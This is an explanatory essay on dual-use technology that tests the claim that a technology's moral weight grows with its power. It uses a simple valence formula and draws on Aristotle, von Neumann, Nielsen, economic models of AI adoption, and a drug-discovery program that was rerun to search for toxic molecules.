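# Dual-Use Technology and the Claim That a Technology's Moral Valence Is Proportional to Its Power

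## What the claim says and how it could be tested

A dual-use technology can be used for both good and harm. An old argument holds that whatever makes such a technology strong enough to do great good also makes it strong enough to do great harm, so its moral importance grows with its power, and the people who use it decide whether the good or the harm prevails. The claim that a technology's moral valence is proportional to its power is a summary of this argument and not any one author's thesis, though the mathematician John von Neumann came close to the idea in a 1955 essay.

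A kitchen knife illustrates the idea. A child's blunt butter knife can hardly hurt anyone, but it can hardly slice a carrot either. A longer, sharper blade is better at both cutting food and injuring people. Grinbaum and Adomaitis (2023), in *Dual Use Concerns of Generative AI and Large Language Models*, cite research in which kitchen knives account for at least half of knife crimes, yet kitchens can't do without them.

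### Two senses of "dual use"

The term "dual use" came out of arms control. Righetti and Boulanin (2026), in *Is open robotics innovation a threat to international peace and security?*, credit it to the US Office of Technology Assessment, which wanted to point out in the 1990s that the technologies behind weapons of mass destruction also had peaceful purposes. Export law still follows this sense. The US export-control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security, defines dual-use items in *"Dual use" and other types of items subject to the EAR* as those with civil applications as well as terrorist, military or mass-destruction ones. The European Union's definition, in EUR-Lex's *Dual use export controls*, covers items, including software, that serve both civil and military purposes.

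In the life sciences, "dual use" gained a second sense: that well-intentioned research could be used for harm. A letter in Issues in Science and Technology's *Limits of Dual Use* (2018) dates this sense to 2001, when Australian researchers accidentally made a lethal mousepox virus. Grinbaum and Adomaitis take the most widely accepted definition from the Fink Report, which the US National Research Council issued in 2004. That definition covers research that could reasonably lead to knowledge, products or technologies that pose a threat to public health, agriculture, the environment or national security.

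Civilian uses of a technology are not always good, and military uses are not always bad. A poxvirus that kills everyone it infects has obvious malign uses, as the same letter points out, but few military ones, because an army cannot control it after release. A drug that relieves post-traumatic stress is beneficial even when the patient is a soldier, and only a strict pacifist thinks every weapon is wrong. Righetti and Boulanin also warn against treating military use as misuse. In OEB Insights' *On Good and Evil* (2023), the philosopher Luciano Floridi calls dual use an empirical assessment, not an ethical one: a supporter of nuclear armament can accept that nuclear energy has civilian and military applications and still consistently hold that it does more good than evil in both.

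The argument about power concerns benefit and harm, so an export-control list is poor evidence for or against it. A long list of military applications doesn't show whether any of them is bad.

### Which things count

If "dual use" means only that someone could do harm with a thing, nearly everything qualifies. Grinbaum and Adomaitis think this definition is far too broad, and suggest reserving the term for technologies with a demonstrable potential for large-scale harm through malice or negligence. Their definition makes sense for a regulator, but it would bias a test of the claim about power because it admits only technologies that are already powerful in the harmful direction. A survey of those technologies would find that powerful technologies are dangerous whether or not the claim was true.

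Forge (2009), in *A Note on the Definition of "Dual Use"*, also narrows the category, by making it depend on circumstances. Forge defines an item as dual use if weapons are not its primary purpose but there is a high enough risk that someone will use it to design or produce a weapon, or a great enough threat that someone will put it into an improvised one. An item's status can therefore change as the threat changes. Scissors, for example, are dual use between the airport security screen and the baggage hall, but not afterwards. Ammonium nitrate is a common fertiliser, but Australia and Saudi Arabia regulate its supply because bomb-makers also want it.

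The definition also depends on a system of values, as Forge admits. Forge counts all weapons innovation as bad, including what friendly states do in the name of defence, and calls this an unargued assumption. Someone who thinks deterrence keeps the peace will count some of the same innovation as good. So two people can agree on every fact about a technology and still disagree about whether it has both good and bad uses.

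*Conceptualizing dual use* (Hähnel, 2024) compares four definitions. The newspaper version describes research for the good of humanity that leads to disaster in the wrong hands. A value-neutral definition covers items suitable for both civilian and military use. The third is the legal definition in the EU regulation, and the fourth, a "teleological" one, depends on the good or bad purposes people pursue with an item. These definitions rest on different views of what makes an item dual use. Determinists point to the item's properties. Intentionalists think that virtually any object becomes dangerous if somebody decides to use it that way. Social contextualists look to the institutions and relationships through which the item passes. Hähnel sides with the contextualists but keeps part of the other views, arguing that a thing can become dual use only if it lends itself to both good and bad results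 and some user intends to misuse it.

### Power, valence, tilt and level

*Power* is the size of the change a technology lets its users make in the world. *Valence* is the net moral value of the technology's effects, which has a sign (good or bad) and a size. *Tilt* is the ratio of a technology's potential benefit to its potential harm, before anyone decides how to use it. Floridi's examples illustrate tilt. A coffee maker can scald someone, but its designers made it to brew coffee, and it does that far better than it injures people. A bayonet can spread chocolate paste, but it does so badly, and its makers made it long and pointed enough to reach a human heart.

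One can judge the *knowledge* behind a technology, the *technique* that knowledge makes possible, or the *artefact*, meaning the finished thing. These three levels correspond roughly to Forge's division of dual-use items into research, technologies and artefacts. In an example Forge takes from the British Medical Association, pest controllers spray a bacterium as a fine aerosol against gypsy moths. Anthrax is a very similar bacterium, so the same technique would serve a weapons programme. Forge thinks a sample of anthrax, by contrast, has no good use, and so does not count it as dual-use, while granting that researchers might learn something useful from working on it.

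Whether a technology seems good, bad or balanced can depend on whether one is judging a field of knowledge, a technique or a single product. It may be true both that microbiology is evenly balanced between good and harm and that a flask of anthrax is simply bad. A field supports many techniques, and each technique can yield many products, so extremes tend to average out at the level of the field. The claim about power should therefore look most plausible for whole fields of knowledge and least plausible for single products.

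### The claim in symbols

Let P be a technology's power, and let b and h be the benefit and the harm that each unit of power makes possible. The potential benefit is then bP, the potential harm is hP, and the tilt is b/h. Let q be the *share of good use*, the fraction of the technology's use that goes to beneficial ends, so that 1 − q goes to harmful ones. The net value of its effects is

V = qbP − (1 − q)hP = P[qb − (1 − q)h].

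V is the valence. P is outside the bracket and is never negative, so more power increases the magnitude of V but cannot change its sign, which the bracket determines.

Suppose that 60 per cent of use is good and that each unit of power makes equal benefit and harm possible, so q = 0.6 and b = h = 1. Then V = P(0.6 − 0.4) = 0.2P, and the technology does more good than harm. If each unit of power instead makes twice as much harm possible, so that h = 2, then V = P(0.6 − 0.8) = −0.2P, and the technology does more harm than good even though people behave exactly as well as before.

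The share of good use at which the two sides cancel follows from setting the bracket to zero:

qb = (1 − q)h, so q(b + h) = h, so q = h/(b + h).

If b and h stay the same, a technology a hundred times as powerful needs no better behaviour from its users to break even. A worse tilt raises the requirement, as the following figures show for b = 1 and a share of good use of 60 per cent.

| Harm per unit of power (h) | Tilt (b/h) | Break-even share of good use | V when P = 1 | V when P = 100 |
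|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 33% | 0.4 | 40 |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 0.2 | 20 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 67% | −0.2 | −20 |
| 9 | 0.11 | 90% | −3 | −300 |

A small improvement is worth more when a technology is more powerful. If q rises by one percentage point, V rises by 0.01 × (b + h) × P. With b = h = 1, that is 0.02 for a technology of power 1 and 2 for a technology of power 100. This is probably the most defensible meaning of "moral importance grows with power", because it holds even if we don't know whether V is positive or negative. Floridi similarly remarks that designing a technology becomes a more significant moral act for engineers as the technology becomes more powerful. In the formula, a designer who lowers h by a given amount raises V by (1 − q)P times that amount.

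Both b and h are averages over many uses, and averages can mislead when most of the harm comes from rare, enormously damaging events. Even if people use a technology well 999 times in 1,000, it does net harm if the average bad use does more than 999 times as much damage as the average good use does good. A high share of good use therefore doesn't show that a technology is beneficial overall without some idea of h.

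Hähnel's three camps fit the formula fairly well. Determinists make claims about b and h, and intentionalists about q. Contextualists think surroundings shape q, and would add that b and h also shift when a product moves from one society to another.

### Three readings of "proportional"

On a weak reading, the claim is that a more powerful technology can do both more good and more harm than a less powerful one, though the balance between them may vary from case to case. Refuting this would require finding a very powerful technology that can do almost no good or almost no harm.

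The strict reading adds that the two potentials rise in the same ratio for every technology, so b/h is the same for knives, vaccines and reactors. This is the full *proportionality claim*, in which power sets the size of a technology's moral valence and use alone sets its sign. It is close to the *neutrality thesis*, the view that technologies have no moral value of their own and that only their users can be judged. The strict reading also judges only the users, but it adds that more is at stake in their choices when the technology is more powerful.

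People also move from these readings to a different claim, that more power is always better or always worse. Neither conclusion follows from benefit and harm both scaling with power. For more power to be always better, the share of good use must stay above h/(b + h) for every technology, and for it to be always worse, the share must stay below.

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) comes closest to a formal version of the claim, with generative AI as its main case. In its model, an economy has many sectors, and each can switch from an old technology to a new one whose quality, Q, grows faster. A sector that switches produces αQ. If the technology turns out to have many harmful uses, which the paper calls a disaster, the sector also suffers damages of δQ. Damages scale with quality because, in their account, harm comes from misusing the same improved capabilities.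 For example, an AI system that writes better also writes better disinformation. Since δ differs from sector to sector, the model fits the weak reading of the claim but not the strict one.

Acemoglu and Lensman's model tells against any simple rule about power. In the model, gradual adoption is best because society does not know at the outset whether a disaster is coming, and some sectors cannot switch back if it does. When damages would exceed output, a faster-growing technology should generally spread more slowly. In one illustration, they set the initial chance of disaster at 20 per cent and let damages range from one to five times a sector's output. Full adoption then takes about 40 years if the technology grows at 2.6 per cent a year and almost 60 years if it grows at 3.8 per cent. When damages are smaller than output, faster growth instead speeds up adoption. Whether extra power is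 a reason to delay adoption or hasten it therefore depends on the ratio of harm to benefit. These results rest on an assumption, not a finding, that damages are proportional to output, and Acemoglu and Lensman describe the uncertainty about their parameter values as huge.

Governments do not act as if one rule covered everything either. The US Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) describes life sciences research as necessary for health, agriculture and readiness against biological threats. It also describes "clear cases" in which the potential benefits do not outweigh the potential risks, and says nobody should do that research anywhere. If b, h and q were the same throughout biology, these judgements could not both be right. The American Society for Microbiology disagrees about where the line falls, objecting in a statement that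 appears in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* that the policy defines several categories broadly and that closing them down would weaken the response to future outbreaks. This disagreement is about the balance in particular kinds of research, and it would make little sense if the balance were the same everywhere.

### What would count against it

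The most direct way to refute the strict reading would be to show that the ratio of benefit to harm, b/h, varies between technologies of roughly equal power. A bayonet and a chef's knife of the same length and sharpness would be a fair comparison. If the chef's knife offers far more benefit for the same capacity to wound, b/h is not constant. Comparing a bayonet with a butter knife proves little, because the bayonet is more powerful and the claim already allows it to do more harm.

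Harm might also grow faster than power. Suppose that potential harm is hP² while potential benefit is still bP, and keep q = 0.6 and b = h = 1. Then V = 0.6P − 0.4P², which is 0.2 at P = 1, the same as before, but zero at P = 1.5 and −0.4 at P = 2. The technology has gone from good to bad only by becoming more powerful, with no change in its design or in anyone's conduct. This cannot happen under the strict reading, so a single well-documented case would refute that reading.

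The share of good use might depend on the technology itself. Righetti and Boulanin observe that only a few well-resourced actors, such as states, can produce nuclear or biological weapons, whereas any motivated person can assemble a mobile weapon from open-source designs and shop-bought drone parts. They also compare open-source software for flying drones with an open-source surgical robot. Someone could do harm with either, but they rate the drone software as the higher risk because people are more likely to misuse it directly and the harm can reach further. If a technology helps determine who uses it and how, then "use sets the sign" is a claim about the technology as well as its users.

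A less obvious problem with P is that part of the claim becomes true by definition if power means how large a change a technology allows and we measure that change by adding up the good and harm it could do. A real test needs a measure of power that is defined independently of good and harm, such as explosive yield, cost per dose or computing speed. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, Q measures productivity, so benefit rises with power automatically, and only the claim that damages rise proportionally could turn out to be false.

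Nobody has measured q, b or h for any technology well enough to settle these questions. The formula is a device for sorting arguments. An engineer who proposes a safety catch is talking about h, and a critic who blames the profit motive is talking about q, so they can both be right and may not be disagreeing. Hähnel doubts that these quantities can be measured at all. Other philosophers have wanted every dual-use analysis to estimate the likelihood and value of each use, and Hähnel replies that this is impossible where the answer depends on context. If Hähnel is right, we can still use the formula to identify what people disagree about, but not to resolve the disagreement.

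The closest attempt to quantify the claim covers science as a whole. Clancy (2023), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, weighs the historical gains in health and income from research against forecasts of engineered pandemics, and asks how great the danger must be before faster science stops being worthwhile. If civilisation-ending catastrophes are excluded, the break-even point is roughly an extra 0.15 per cent of the population dying each year, and the available forecasts are well below that. If they are included, the answer depends on which forecasters one believes. The forecasts come from a tournament of 170 people, half of them specialists and half "superforecasters", who have a record of accuracy on short-term questions. Clancy estimates that the specialists' figure for annual mortality risk is 20 times the superforecasters', and that their figure for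 annual extinction risk is 140 times as high. In one version of the model, the specialists' figures make faster science not worthwhile for anyone who values the future at more than 100 years of present welfare, while the superforecasters' figures make it worthwhile unless one values the long-run future extremely highly. The two groups remained this far apart even though participants typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament, debated across groups and revised their answers.

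## Why useful power and harmful power might grow together

Nobody has measured the benefits and harms well, so the case for proportionality rests mainly on arguments about what power is and how people get it. The oldest of these arguments concern personal skills such as medicine and public speaking. Later writers applied them to science as a whole, and in 2022 a drug company described a small test of the idea on its own software.

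### Skills that work both ways

In the *Rhetoric*, written in the fourth century BC, Aristotle answers the objection that people who are taught to persuade might use this power unjustly and do great harm. He replies that the same could be said of every good thing except virtue, and above all of the most useful ones, such as strength, health, wealth and generalship. A person can do the greatest good by using these rightly and the greatest harm by using them wrongly.

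Aristotle says that the most useful things can also do the most harm. This is a stronger claim than that people can misuse anything, and it is close to the weak reading of the proportionality claim. He doesn't explain here why virtue is an exception, but presumably it is because virtue includes using other things well. A general who massacres prisoners is still skilled in command, but he has shown that he lacks justice. In the formula from the previous section, generalship adds to P and virtue adds to q.

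Aristotle explains in the *Metaphysics* (in *The Complete Aristotle*) why a skill can be used for both good and harm. He says that something hot can only heat, whereas medicine can produce either health or disease, because medicine is a body of knowledge and nobody can know what health is without also knowing what it is to lack it. A doctor who knows how much of a sedative will help a patient sleep also knows that a larger dose would be dangerous.

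This raises a problem that Aristotle takes up later in the same book. A hot object heats whatever it touches, without anyone deciding that it should. If medical knowledge took effect automatically too, it would make the same patient healthy and ill at the same time, which is impossible. Something besides the skill must determine which happens, and Aristotle says that this is desire or will. The idea that power determines how large an effect is, while use determines whether it is good or bad, is therefore very old.

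Aristotle, however, thought the two directions were unequal. In the *Metaphysics*, he says that medical knowledge applies mainly to health and only incidentally to disease, because we understand disease as the removal of health. In the *Rhetoric*, he says that the true and better side of a dispute is practically always easier to prove and to believe. If he is right, teaching everyone rhetoric would help honest speakers more than liars, and b would be greater than h. His position is consistent, though he may be too optimistic about audiences.

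A technology can be dual use because the same knowledge allows opposite effects, as in medicine, or because the same effect is good in one place and bad in another, as with fire and explosives. A fire that cooks dinner in the hearth will destroy the house if it reaches the curtains. The link between benefit and harm seems tighter for explosives than for medicine. A charge that breaks more rock will also break more of a city wall, and someone who can use it in a quarry needs to learn little to use it against the wall.

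Plato had made a related point about protection in the first book of the *Republic*. When Polemarchus says that justice is useful for keeping money safe, Socrates gets him to agree that the boxer who is best at landing blows is also best at guarding against them, that whoever can best ward off a disease can best pass it on unnoticed, and that a good guard of an army is good at stealing the enemy's plans. A skilled guard of anything must then be a skilled thief of it, so the just man, who is good at guarding money, turns out to be a kind of thief. Socrates is teasing, and a common interpretation is that the absurd result shows justice can't be merely a skill, which fits with Aristotle's exemption of virtue. The guard example is awkward for anyone who hopes to avoid the problem by learning only how to protect things, because a locksmith has to understand how burglars open locks.

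### Von Neumann and the size of the earth

A skilled man in ancient Greece could harm only the people that he, or at most his army, could physically reach. In *Can We Survive Technology?* (1955), von Neumann, then a member of the US Atomic Energy Commission, argued that technology was removing limits of this kind.

Von Neumann's argument begins with the industrial revolution, which brought cheaper energy, easier control and faster communication. He thought these had mostly let people do bigger things in the same time, rather than the same things in less time, because human habits and reaction times set the pace of most activities. Each activity therefore affected a larger area. While there was territory to expand into and political units could grow, this expansion absorbed the tensions that new technology created. By the middle of the twentieth century, it was reaching the limits of the earth's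 size. In his view, even the larger countries of continental western Europe had been inadequate as military units by 1940, and nuclear weapons threatened to make every country too small.

He then considers developments that he expected to continue: abundant energy, automation, better communications and control of the climate. All are useful, but they depend on techniques that would also be useful for destruction. A nuclear bomb, for instance, is an extreme member of a family of techniques that includes useful ways to release energy and turn one element into another. Most of these developments also tend to let people anywhere on earth cause effects anywhere else.

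His most detailed example is climate control. He thought that spreading a microscopic layer of coloured matter over ice would melt it, and that the investment would be comparable to that of building the railways. Dust high in the atmosphere would cool the planet. He estimated that if the dust from the 1883 eruption of Krakatoa had stayed up for fifteen years, rather than about three, it might have lowered the world's temperature by six degrees Fahrenheit. Engineers who understood the atmosphere well enough to weaken hurricanes would also understand it well enough to wage climatic warfare. Measures they took in the Arctic might also change the weather in temperate countries.

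Von Neumann concludes that with such techniques, "the more useful they could be, the more unstabilizing their effects can also be". He sees the danger as intrinsic to technological power, not as the result of one especially destructive invention, so he thinks banning particular technologies would not resolve the crisis.

Instability is not quite the same as harm. Von Neumann feared that even a minor invention in nuclear weaponry could now be decisive before the other side had time to devise a response. A world in that condition is dangerous, but it may go for decades without a nuclear war, as ours has. The word "can" also limits von Neumann's claim to potential. He says that the potential for instability rises with the potential for usefulness, but he does not say how quickly, and his argument does not imply a rate.

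He thought that energy might be free within a few decades, and that people would probably be intervening in the climate on a huge scale by then. Neither has happened, although he warned that most first guesses about such changes are mistaken. His reasoning doesn't depend on the dates, but without climate control as an example, it relies heavily on nuclear technology, and one technology is weak evidence for a general rule.

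He notes in passing that burning coal and oil may already have warmed the world by about one degree Fahrenheit, which is in some ways a better example. Even when used as intended, each tonne of coal gives off both useful heat and carbon dioxide, so the benefit and the emissions both grow with the amount people burn. However, this case fits badly with the idea that whether a technology is good or bad depends on how it is used, because the same use does both good and harm.

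The formula in the previous section assumes that good use does no damage. To allow for side effects, let s be the harm that comes with each unit of good use. The net value is then

V = P[q(b − s) − (1 − q)h].

With q = 0.6 and b = h = 1, V was 0.2P. If s is 0.4, V becomes P(0.6 × 0.6 − 0.4) = −0.04P. The technology now does slightly more harm than good, although most people still use it for good ends. Persuading more people to do so would help, and so would reducing the side effects of good uses, for example by making a furnace cleaner.

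### Control in both directions

In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2024) reads von Neumann's essay as an argument about technology in general. He holds that as people understand the world more deeply, they gain more power both to improve it and to damage it. In *ASI existential risk*, Nielsen (2025) calls a deep understanding of reality intrinsically dual use. Both essays are mainly about superintelligent AI, which Nielsen expects to speed up the discovery of both helpful and dangerous technologies, but his argument about understanding does not depend on AI.

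In a January 2026 talk, *Which Future?*, Nielsen (2026) argues that people who learn to control a system to improve outcomes can very often use the same control to make outcomes worse. One example is engineering viruses for medicine. Doctors already use modified viruses to treat spinal muscular atrophy and melanoma, and many research groups would like to design new ones much more nearly from scratch. To make such treatments safe and effective, researchers have to learn what controls how a virus spreads, causes lethal side effects and escapes the immune system. This knowledge is neither good nor bad in itself, and it would also help someone who wanted to make a more dangerous virus.

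This gives a reason for Aristotle's point about medicine. Suppose a treatment works by adjusting some quantity, such as blood pressure. A doctor who can only raise it cannot treat a patient whose pressure is too high, so treating everyone requires being able to both raise and lower it. For any given patient, one of those directions is likely to be wrong. The more quantities medicine can adjust, and the further it can move them, the more good and the more harm a doctor could do.

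Nielsen's example is quantum mechanics, the theory of matter at very small scales. Physicists developed it in the early twentieth century, and it led to semiconductors and much of modern materials science and molecular biology. It also helped lead to nuclear weapons. Nielsen asks whether humanity should have given up the theory and its benefits to avoid the bomb, and observes that few people would say yes. Physicists working out how electrons and nuclei behave could hardly have chosen to learn only the parts that would later be used in computers.

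The example is convincing about knowledge, but less so about what people build with it. A semiconductor factory doesn't produce uranium or plutonium suitable for a bomb. Nielsen notes that this material is the main obstacle to making one, and that the countries with nuclear weapons still control it fairly well. So a country can have many computers and no nuclear bombs, even though both rely on the same theory.

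Nuclear weapons also don't fit the idea of control in two directions very well, as Nielsen concedes in a footnote. A bomb depends on a chain reaction that grows explosively because each splitting nucleus sets off more than one other, which is different in kind from adjusting a reactor in the wrong direction. Nielsen therefore calls the argument a heuristic, though a powerful one, and falls back on the more general point that fundamental understanding comes before all its applications, good and bad, and that there is no reason to assume in advance that it will favour either.

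More understanding can also prevent harm. Nielsen describes Castle Bravo, an American nuclear test in the Pacific in 1954. Its designers expected an explosion of 6 megatons and got 15, because they had assumed that one of the two forms of lithium in the bomb would be inert. The fallout exposed more than a thousand people to serious levels of radiation. A better understanding of lithium would have spared many of them. In 1946, by contrast, physicists calculated whether a thermonuclear explosion could set fire to the atmosphere and correctly concluded that it would not.

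Nielsen also mentions asbestos, leaded petrol and the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, all introduced by people who meant to help. The harm came from dangers people did not know about or did not take seriously. New knowledge may therefore increase the damage people can do on purpose while reducing the damage they do by accident. h includes both kinds of damage, so it need not rise every time understanding does.

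### A drug-discovery program in reverse

The closest thing to an experiment on two-way control comes from Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company that uses AI to look for treatments for rare and infectious diseases. The organisers of a Swiss conference on chemical and biological weapons asked the company to speak about how people could misuse such software. Fabio Urbina, Sean Ekins and their colleagues took a program they normally used to find drugs while avoiding toxic molecules, and set it to look for toxic ones.

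According to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*, the program produced 40,000 substances in under six hours. They included known chemical weapons and new molecules that the program predicted would be more toxic than an existing nerve agent. Urbina said the work was no different from the company's earlier searches for drugs. King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022) confirms that the researchers made none of the molecules.

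The result supports the two-way argument in one respect. The company had spent years building software to improve health, and its researchers, who said they had never thought of misuse before the invitation, found that most of the work needed to search for poisons was already done. The same program predicts toxicity in either case, so a better predictor should be better at both avoiding toxic molecules and finding them.

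Stańczak and Niazi (2026) generalize this in *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review of computational methods for designing cancer drugs. They say that the better these methods become at finding molecules that bind to difficult targets, the better they become at finding molecules that do harm. They caution that the toxicity test showed how easily someone could redirect the software and how many candidates the search would yield, but not that the candidates were toxic, because nobody tested them.

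Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, doubts that we can learn much about weapons from the test. She told Scientific American that past weapons programmes have repeatedly shown that what seems possible in theory may not be possible in practice. Elana Fertig, a quantitative scientist at Johns Hopkins University, thought that such software could still speed up the process. Both may be right, since a faster start does not help much if most programmes fail at the later steps.

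A list of promising drugs is also a long way from a medicine. Stańczak and Niazi cite an analysis of roughly sixty AI-discovered molecules that had entered clinical development. About 80 to 90 per cent of those that completed the first phase of trials, which mainly checks safety, succeeded. In the second phase, which tests whether a drug works, about 40 per cent succeeded, much the same as for other drugs. The sample is small and the companies chose what to disclose, but the results suggest that software can improve the design of molecules without making the later stages any easier.

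We therefore can't work out the ratio of benefit to harm from the figure of 40,000 without knowing how many useful medicines and how many usable weapons the same amount of computing would produce, and how much good or damage each would do. A medicine has to cure people without hurting them, which is a more demanding standard than a weapon has to meet. But someone has to manufacture the weapon, keep it stable and deliver it, usually in secret. These obstacles are so different that it would be a coincidence if they reduced the benefit and the harm by the same proportion.

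### From an advantage over nature to an advantage over people

A broader argument is that any useful technology lets its owners do something other people can't, and that they can use this competitive advantage for conquest. For example, foundries that could cast large bronze bells could also cast cannon, and the compass guided warships as well as merchant ships. The chemical industry that grew out of synthetic dyes went on to make explosives and poison gas. Armies used photography for reconnaissance and steam trains to move troops.

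This argument also covers technologies that have no obvious setting to reverse or adjust to make them harmful. A camera, for example, can photograph an enemy's trenches. The argument also suggests why a technology's power should matter. An invention that gives its owner only a slight advantage over nature will usually give only a slight advantage over a rival, whereas steam power transformed both industry and war.

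However, the examples are hand-picked. They were chosen to show civilian inventions going to war, so we can't infer from them how many inventions never did. A fairer test would start from a list chosen without war in mind, such as all the patents from a particular year, and trace what became of each. Researchers would still have to decide what counts as military use. Under a loose enough definition, even agriculture is a military technology because it feeds soldiers, and the pattern would then be uninformative because it would hold for everything. Military use is also not always harmful, as explained in the previous section.

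When a technology spreads, the advantage it gives over nature remains, but the advantage it gives over rivals largely cancels out. Everyone can eat more if every farmer in the world gets better fertiliser, whereas no navy gains an edge if they all get the compass. The navies may still do each other more damage than before, but that harm depends on who else has the technology, which is much less true of the fertiliser's effect on a field.

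### Why equal growth does not follow

Exceptions aside, these arguments give good reason to expect potential benefit and potential harm to rise together, which is the weak reading of the claim. The strict reading also requires the ratio between them to stay constant, but two quantities can both rise while their ratio changes a great deal, as a child's height and weight do.

Nielsen's idea of control in both directions looks at first as if it might deliver the strict reading, because anyone who can turn a dial one way can turn it equally far the other way. But turning it equally far doesn't mean doing equal good and harm. Suppose that a patient has a temperature of 39°C, that 37°C is ideal, and that the damage to the patient is the square of the distance from the ideal. At 39°C the damage is 2² = 4. Someone who can change the temperature by d degrees, where d is no more than 2, can do the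 following:

benefit from cooling = 4 − (2 − d)² = 4d − d²

harm from heating = (2 + d)² − 4 = 4d + d².

When d is very small, d² is negligible, so the benefit and harm are almost equal. The difference between them increases as d grows. Beyond two degrees, more power continues to add to the harm but not to the benefit, since a sensible doctor will stop at 37°C.

| Largest change the user can make | Benefit from cooling | Harm from heating | Tilt (b/h) |
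|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1°C | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.95 |
| 1°C | 3 | 5 | 0.60 |
| 2°C | 4 | 12 | 0.33 |
| 3°C | 4 | 21 | 0.19 |

The squared damage is an invented assumption, and other cases go the opposite way. A farmer on barren land who learns to control the soil's acidity may raise the harvest from nothing to a full crop, but can't reduce it below nothing. The room for improvement and the room for damage depend on the patient or the field as well as on the technology. So the argument from two-way control supports a nearly constant ratio only for small changes, while the proportionality claim is supposed to hold for very powerful technologies, which make large changes.

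Nielsen doesn't claim that the ratio of good to bad is fixed. To Nielsen, it is an empirical question about our universe whether deeper understanding tends to produce more good or more bad, and logic can't answer it. In the same talk, Nielsen sketches two curves, one for life-enabling capabilities and one for destructive ones, which move further from zero as understanding deepens. Nielsen calls such pictures aids to intuition, not rigorous models. Nielsen thinks the benefits have mostly been worth the harms so far, but also takes seriously the philosopher Nick Bostrom's hypothesis that some discovery could make it cheap and easy to devastate civilisation. If the two potentials always rose in the same ratio, such a discovery would have to offer equally enormous benefits, and the argument doesn't guarantee that it would.

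People can also change the ratio deliberately. *Censoring chemical data to mitigate dual use risk* (Campbell, Herington and White, 2026) found that a chemical model trained without sensitive data could still extrapolate to them, but that adding noise to those data instead weakened the model's predictions in the sensitive region.

The claim is less plausible for finished products than for knowledge and skill. A doctor can use medical knowledge to heal or to poison, but a plaster cast made with that knowledge holds a broken arm still and is of little use for injuring someone. A locksmith's skill would be very useful to a burglar, but the lock on a front door helps the people who live there far more than it helps a burglar.

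## Whether a technology can lean towards good or harm by design

A front-door lock seems to lean towards good because it helps householders far more than burglars. A defender of the neutrality thesis would reply that the householder may be good and the burglar bad, but the lock is only a piece of metal, which it makes no sense to praise or blame.

### The case for neutrality

Most people who believe that artefacts carry no moral values think this too obvious to need an argument. *Technology and Neutrality* (Heyndels, 2023) reconstructs one that the philosopher Joseph Pitt gave in 2014. Pitt assumes that an artefact could embody moral values only if someone could find them by examining it. In roads and bridges he sees bricks, stones and pavement, and he asks what colour the values are and how much they weigh. To Pitt, a value is a person's or group's endorsement of some state of affairs, and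 it moves them to act. Bridges don't endorse anything, so he concludes that the values belong to people.

The variety of uses people find for the same object supports Pitt. Heyndels quotes the mathematician Hannah Fry, who writes that GPS was invented to launch nuclear missiles and now helps deliver pizzas. If GPS had contained a military value, it is hard to see what happened to that value when pizza companies began using it. The thesis is also morally attractive because it keeps the blame for a murder on the murderer. But Heyndels points out that developers can use it to avoid responsibility for the bad effects of what they make.

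Even if Pitt is right about all this, the strict reading of the proportionality claim could still be wrong. A technology's tilt towards good or harm depends on ordinary physical properties such as length, sharpness and heat, not on values it contains. Someone can deny that a bayonet contains any values and still agree that its shape suits it to killing.

Heyndels also describes a weaker version of the neutrality thesis, closer to the claim about power, in which artefacts do embody values, but always conflicting ones that cancel out. This would mean that b = h for every technology, whereas the strict reading requires only that the ratio be the same for every technology. Heyndels doubts that we can make sense of adding and subtracting values, or that they would always cancel if we could.

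### What a thing is for, and what it makes easy

Heyndels thinks that Pitt fails to find values in a bridge because he describes it only as a physical object. A complete list of a hammer's physical properties would not tell us that it was a bad hammer, because a lump of matter can't malfunction. We can call it broken only if we know what hammers are for, and that involves the intentions of the people who make and use them.

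Researchers can use ordinary methods to find out what an artefact is for. Historians read documents to learn why a planner built something, and sociologists can identify functions that nobody intended, such as how a totem pole strengthens a tribe's sense of identity. Once we know an artefact's purpose, we can judge it. Heyndels's examples include sea dikes, which the Dutch built to protect people from floods, and city benches with spikes that stop homeless people from sleeping on them. People mostly use both as their makers intended.

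A technology's intended purpose can also differ from its actual use. By most accounts, Alfred Nobel did not intend people to use dynamite for killing. Heyndels thinks that if most later uses of an artefact deserve a different moral judgement from its original purpose, it can come to embody a different value. This is sensible, but it means that design alone does not determine an artefact's value. On this view, GPS would have improved morally as people came to use it more often for delivering pizzas than for launching missiles, even though the satellites had not changed and a change in use alone does not alter a technology's tilt.

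Langdon Winner's 1980 essay *Do Artifacts Have Politics* argues that artefacts can have political properties, though Winner concedes that looking for virtues or evils in steel and plastic seems "just plain wrong". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Technology* divides the argument into two claims. The first is that some technologies require a particular way of organising people, or at least fit it much better than others. Railways and nuclear power, for example, seem to need a central authority to run them. The second is that other technologies have political effects because of how someone chose to design them.

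Winner's best-known example of a political design is the low bridges that the planner Robert Moses ordered on Long Island, which made some places harder to reach by public transport. Winner argued that the bridges reflected Moses's racial prejudice, but other scholars have disputed the evidence for this motive. Heyndels replies that the argument against Pitt doesn't depend on the story being true. Pitt says that artefacts *cannot* embody values, so even a hypothetical bridge that embodied them would refute his claim.

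Moses's motive affects how much we should blame him, but it matters much less for tilt, because a bridge that is too low for a bus keeps buses out whatever its designer intended. The claim about nuclear power bears on tilt only indirectly. Central control might prevent misuse by keeping dangerous material away from most people, or it might give too much power to the few in charge. A technology can therefore favour a political arrangement without favouring good or harm.

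An object with many possible uses still makes some of them much easier than others. Philosophers and designers call the uses that an object makes possible or easy its *affordances*. *How guns change people* (2012) grants that people could throw guns like frisbees, dig with them or hang them over the fireplace. Few people regularly do, because guns are not well suited to these uses. We therefore learn little about a technology from a list of its possible uses unless we also know how well it serves each one.

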